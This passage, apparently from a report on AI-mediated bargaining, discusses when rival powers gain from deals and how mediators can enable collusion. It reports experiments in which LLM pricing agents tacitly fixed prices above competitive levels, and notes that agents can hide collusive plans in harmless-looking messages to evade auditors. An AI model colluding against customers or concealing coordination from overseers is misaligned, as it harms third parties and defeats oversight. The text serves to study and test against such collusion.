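The side that is ahead may still prefer to wait. Suppose it has an 80% chance of winning, and the two sides would divide the gain from any deal equally. A deal today would give it about 5,789 units. If that chance is equally likely to move to 70% or 90%, waiting is worth about 6,091 units to it, after allowing for its dislike of risk. For the other side, waiting reduces the value of a deal from 4,211 units to 3,759. The weaker side can therefore offer 400 of its units for an immediate deal, and both will be better off than by waiting.

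These gains depend heavily on how much the two powers dislike risk. If each valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth as much to them together as any division of the resources, and their only reason to make a deal would be to avoid the losses from the struggle. A leader that wants as much as possible, or is overconfident, may see little reason to sign.

The eventual winner would also have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace so that neither can break away, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. It also warns that people may sign away too much before they understand what they are giving up, and suggests limits such as barring anyone from committing more than 10% of their future resources. Agreeing only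 to use a mediator would commit the parties to less than agreeing on how to divide everything.

AI developers may find it easier to agree with each other than their future systems would. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that developers know little about which arrangement would favour them, but can be fairly sure that a catastrophic conflict would harm them all. More capable systems would see more clearly who gains from each arrangement, and so would have more to disagree about.

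Developers could make their systems compatible or build a single system together. Torges also mentions that an outside company might create a bargaining module so useful that every developer adopts it. A mediator could spread the same way, without a treaty.

But the developers may still fail to agree, because each may prefer a different arrangement. In a close race, each may also have to choose before seeing what the others have done. If they release new systems repeatedly, each may hold out, hoping the others will adapt. Coordination is easiest when one developer is clearly ahead and the others follow, although the leader may then need an agreement less.

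### When cooperation harms other people

In Forethought's example, an even split gives each power 5,000 units and leaves nothing for anyone else. Forethought argues that two powers would still be better for the world than one, because people could compare two systems and the powers could trade. But neither the parties to a deal nor a mediator that works only for them has any particular reason to protect outsiders.

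Price-fixing is the clearest danger to outsiders. Two sellers who compete on price face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cutting the price is defection, so a mediator that helps them cooperate also helps them overcharge. In CoopEval's traveller's dilemma, for example, nobody represented the customer, and cooperation meant that both sellers charged the highest price.

AI agents can collude even without a mediator. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market over many rounds. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but not how demand depended on prices. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and "myopic" agents to focus only on the short term. They also varied how much of their competitors' price history the agents could see.

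| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two myopic agents** | about 0% |
| **Two patient agents** | 22% |
| **One patient, one myopic** | 10% |
| **One with more price data than the other** | 7% |
| **One larger model, one smaller, both patient** | 21% |
| **Three patient agents** | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 11% |
| **Five patient agents** | 3% |

The patient agents often said they set their prices to avoid a price war. This is tacit collusion, which *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines as informal cooperation by firms that watch and match each other's moves without communicating directly. It works if each seller cares enough about future profits and expects the others to notice and punish a price cut. A seller with poor data can't reliably detect a cut, so its threat to punish one is less credible.

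A shared mediator could remove the differences that kept prices down in this experiment. If it gave both sellers the same data, for example, the price increase might go from 7% back towards 22%. Keppo and colleagues didn't test a mediator, but they see their result as support for the theory behind the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information-sharing. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes the alleged arrangement as "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which landlords coordinated through RealPage's price recommendations without having to deal with each other.

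The mediator in the pie dispute hid weakness to prevent a war, but obfuscation can also harm customers by helping firms avoid competition. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, model an intermediary that knows the state of the market and reveals only what maximizes competing firms' combined profits. When the firms are uncertain about demand, its best policy is to reveal demand only when it is below a certain level. A firm usually gains most by undercutting its rivals when demand is high, so hiding high demand makes it easier to keep prices up. Under some conditions, prices even exceed what a monopolist would charge.

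Buyers can sometimes make such a mediator useless by revealing less about an auction's result. *Mediated Collusion* (Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) studies auctions where an intermediary recommends bids to a cartel and can punish bidders that disobey. If the auctioneer announces only the winner, or only the winner and the winning bid, the cartel gains nothing from the intermediary. This defence is attractive because the auctioneer doesn't have to detect the cartel, but it may make it harder for losing bidders to check that the auction was fair.

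### Testing mediators for harm to outsiders

Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards", based on the model cards in which AI companies describe what a model is for and where it fails. A card would state what a mediator or other cooperation mechanism needs in order to work, what its designers have proved about it, which version they tested, how well it performed and what safety failures they saw. Tewolde also wants evaluators to ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it. Researchers are now examining whether mechanisms that help agents cooperate also help them collude against third parties, and whether stronger agents can use them to exploit weaker ones.

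A basic test of a mediator would add a customer who takes no part in the talks and compare that customer's payoff with and without the mediator. CoopEval's traveller's dilemma would fail this test. A more realistic version could repeat Keppo and colleagues' experiment with a mediator between the sellers. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and a card without one could make a price-fixing service look successful.

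Testers also need to look for collusion that agents try to hide. *Colosseum* (2026) provides a framework for auditing groups of agents that are supposed to share a goal but may have hidden objectives. Agents can conceal their plans in messages that look harmless, so auditors who only read the messages could miss the collusion.

It is also worth checking the agents' instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which one prompt led pricing agents to write more about keeping prices up, and another led them to write more about undercutting. In additional tests by Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. A mediator's operator could require such instructions, but a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to add them voluntarily.

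Confidentiality makes enforcement harder. An enclave that deletes both sides' reports protects honest parties from leaks, but it also destroys evidence that a competition authority might need. As a compromise, the enclave could keep an encrypted record that a court could open, with the keys split among several institutions. The parties would then have to trust those institutions with their secrets, so some would refuse to use the mediator.
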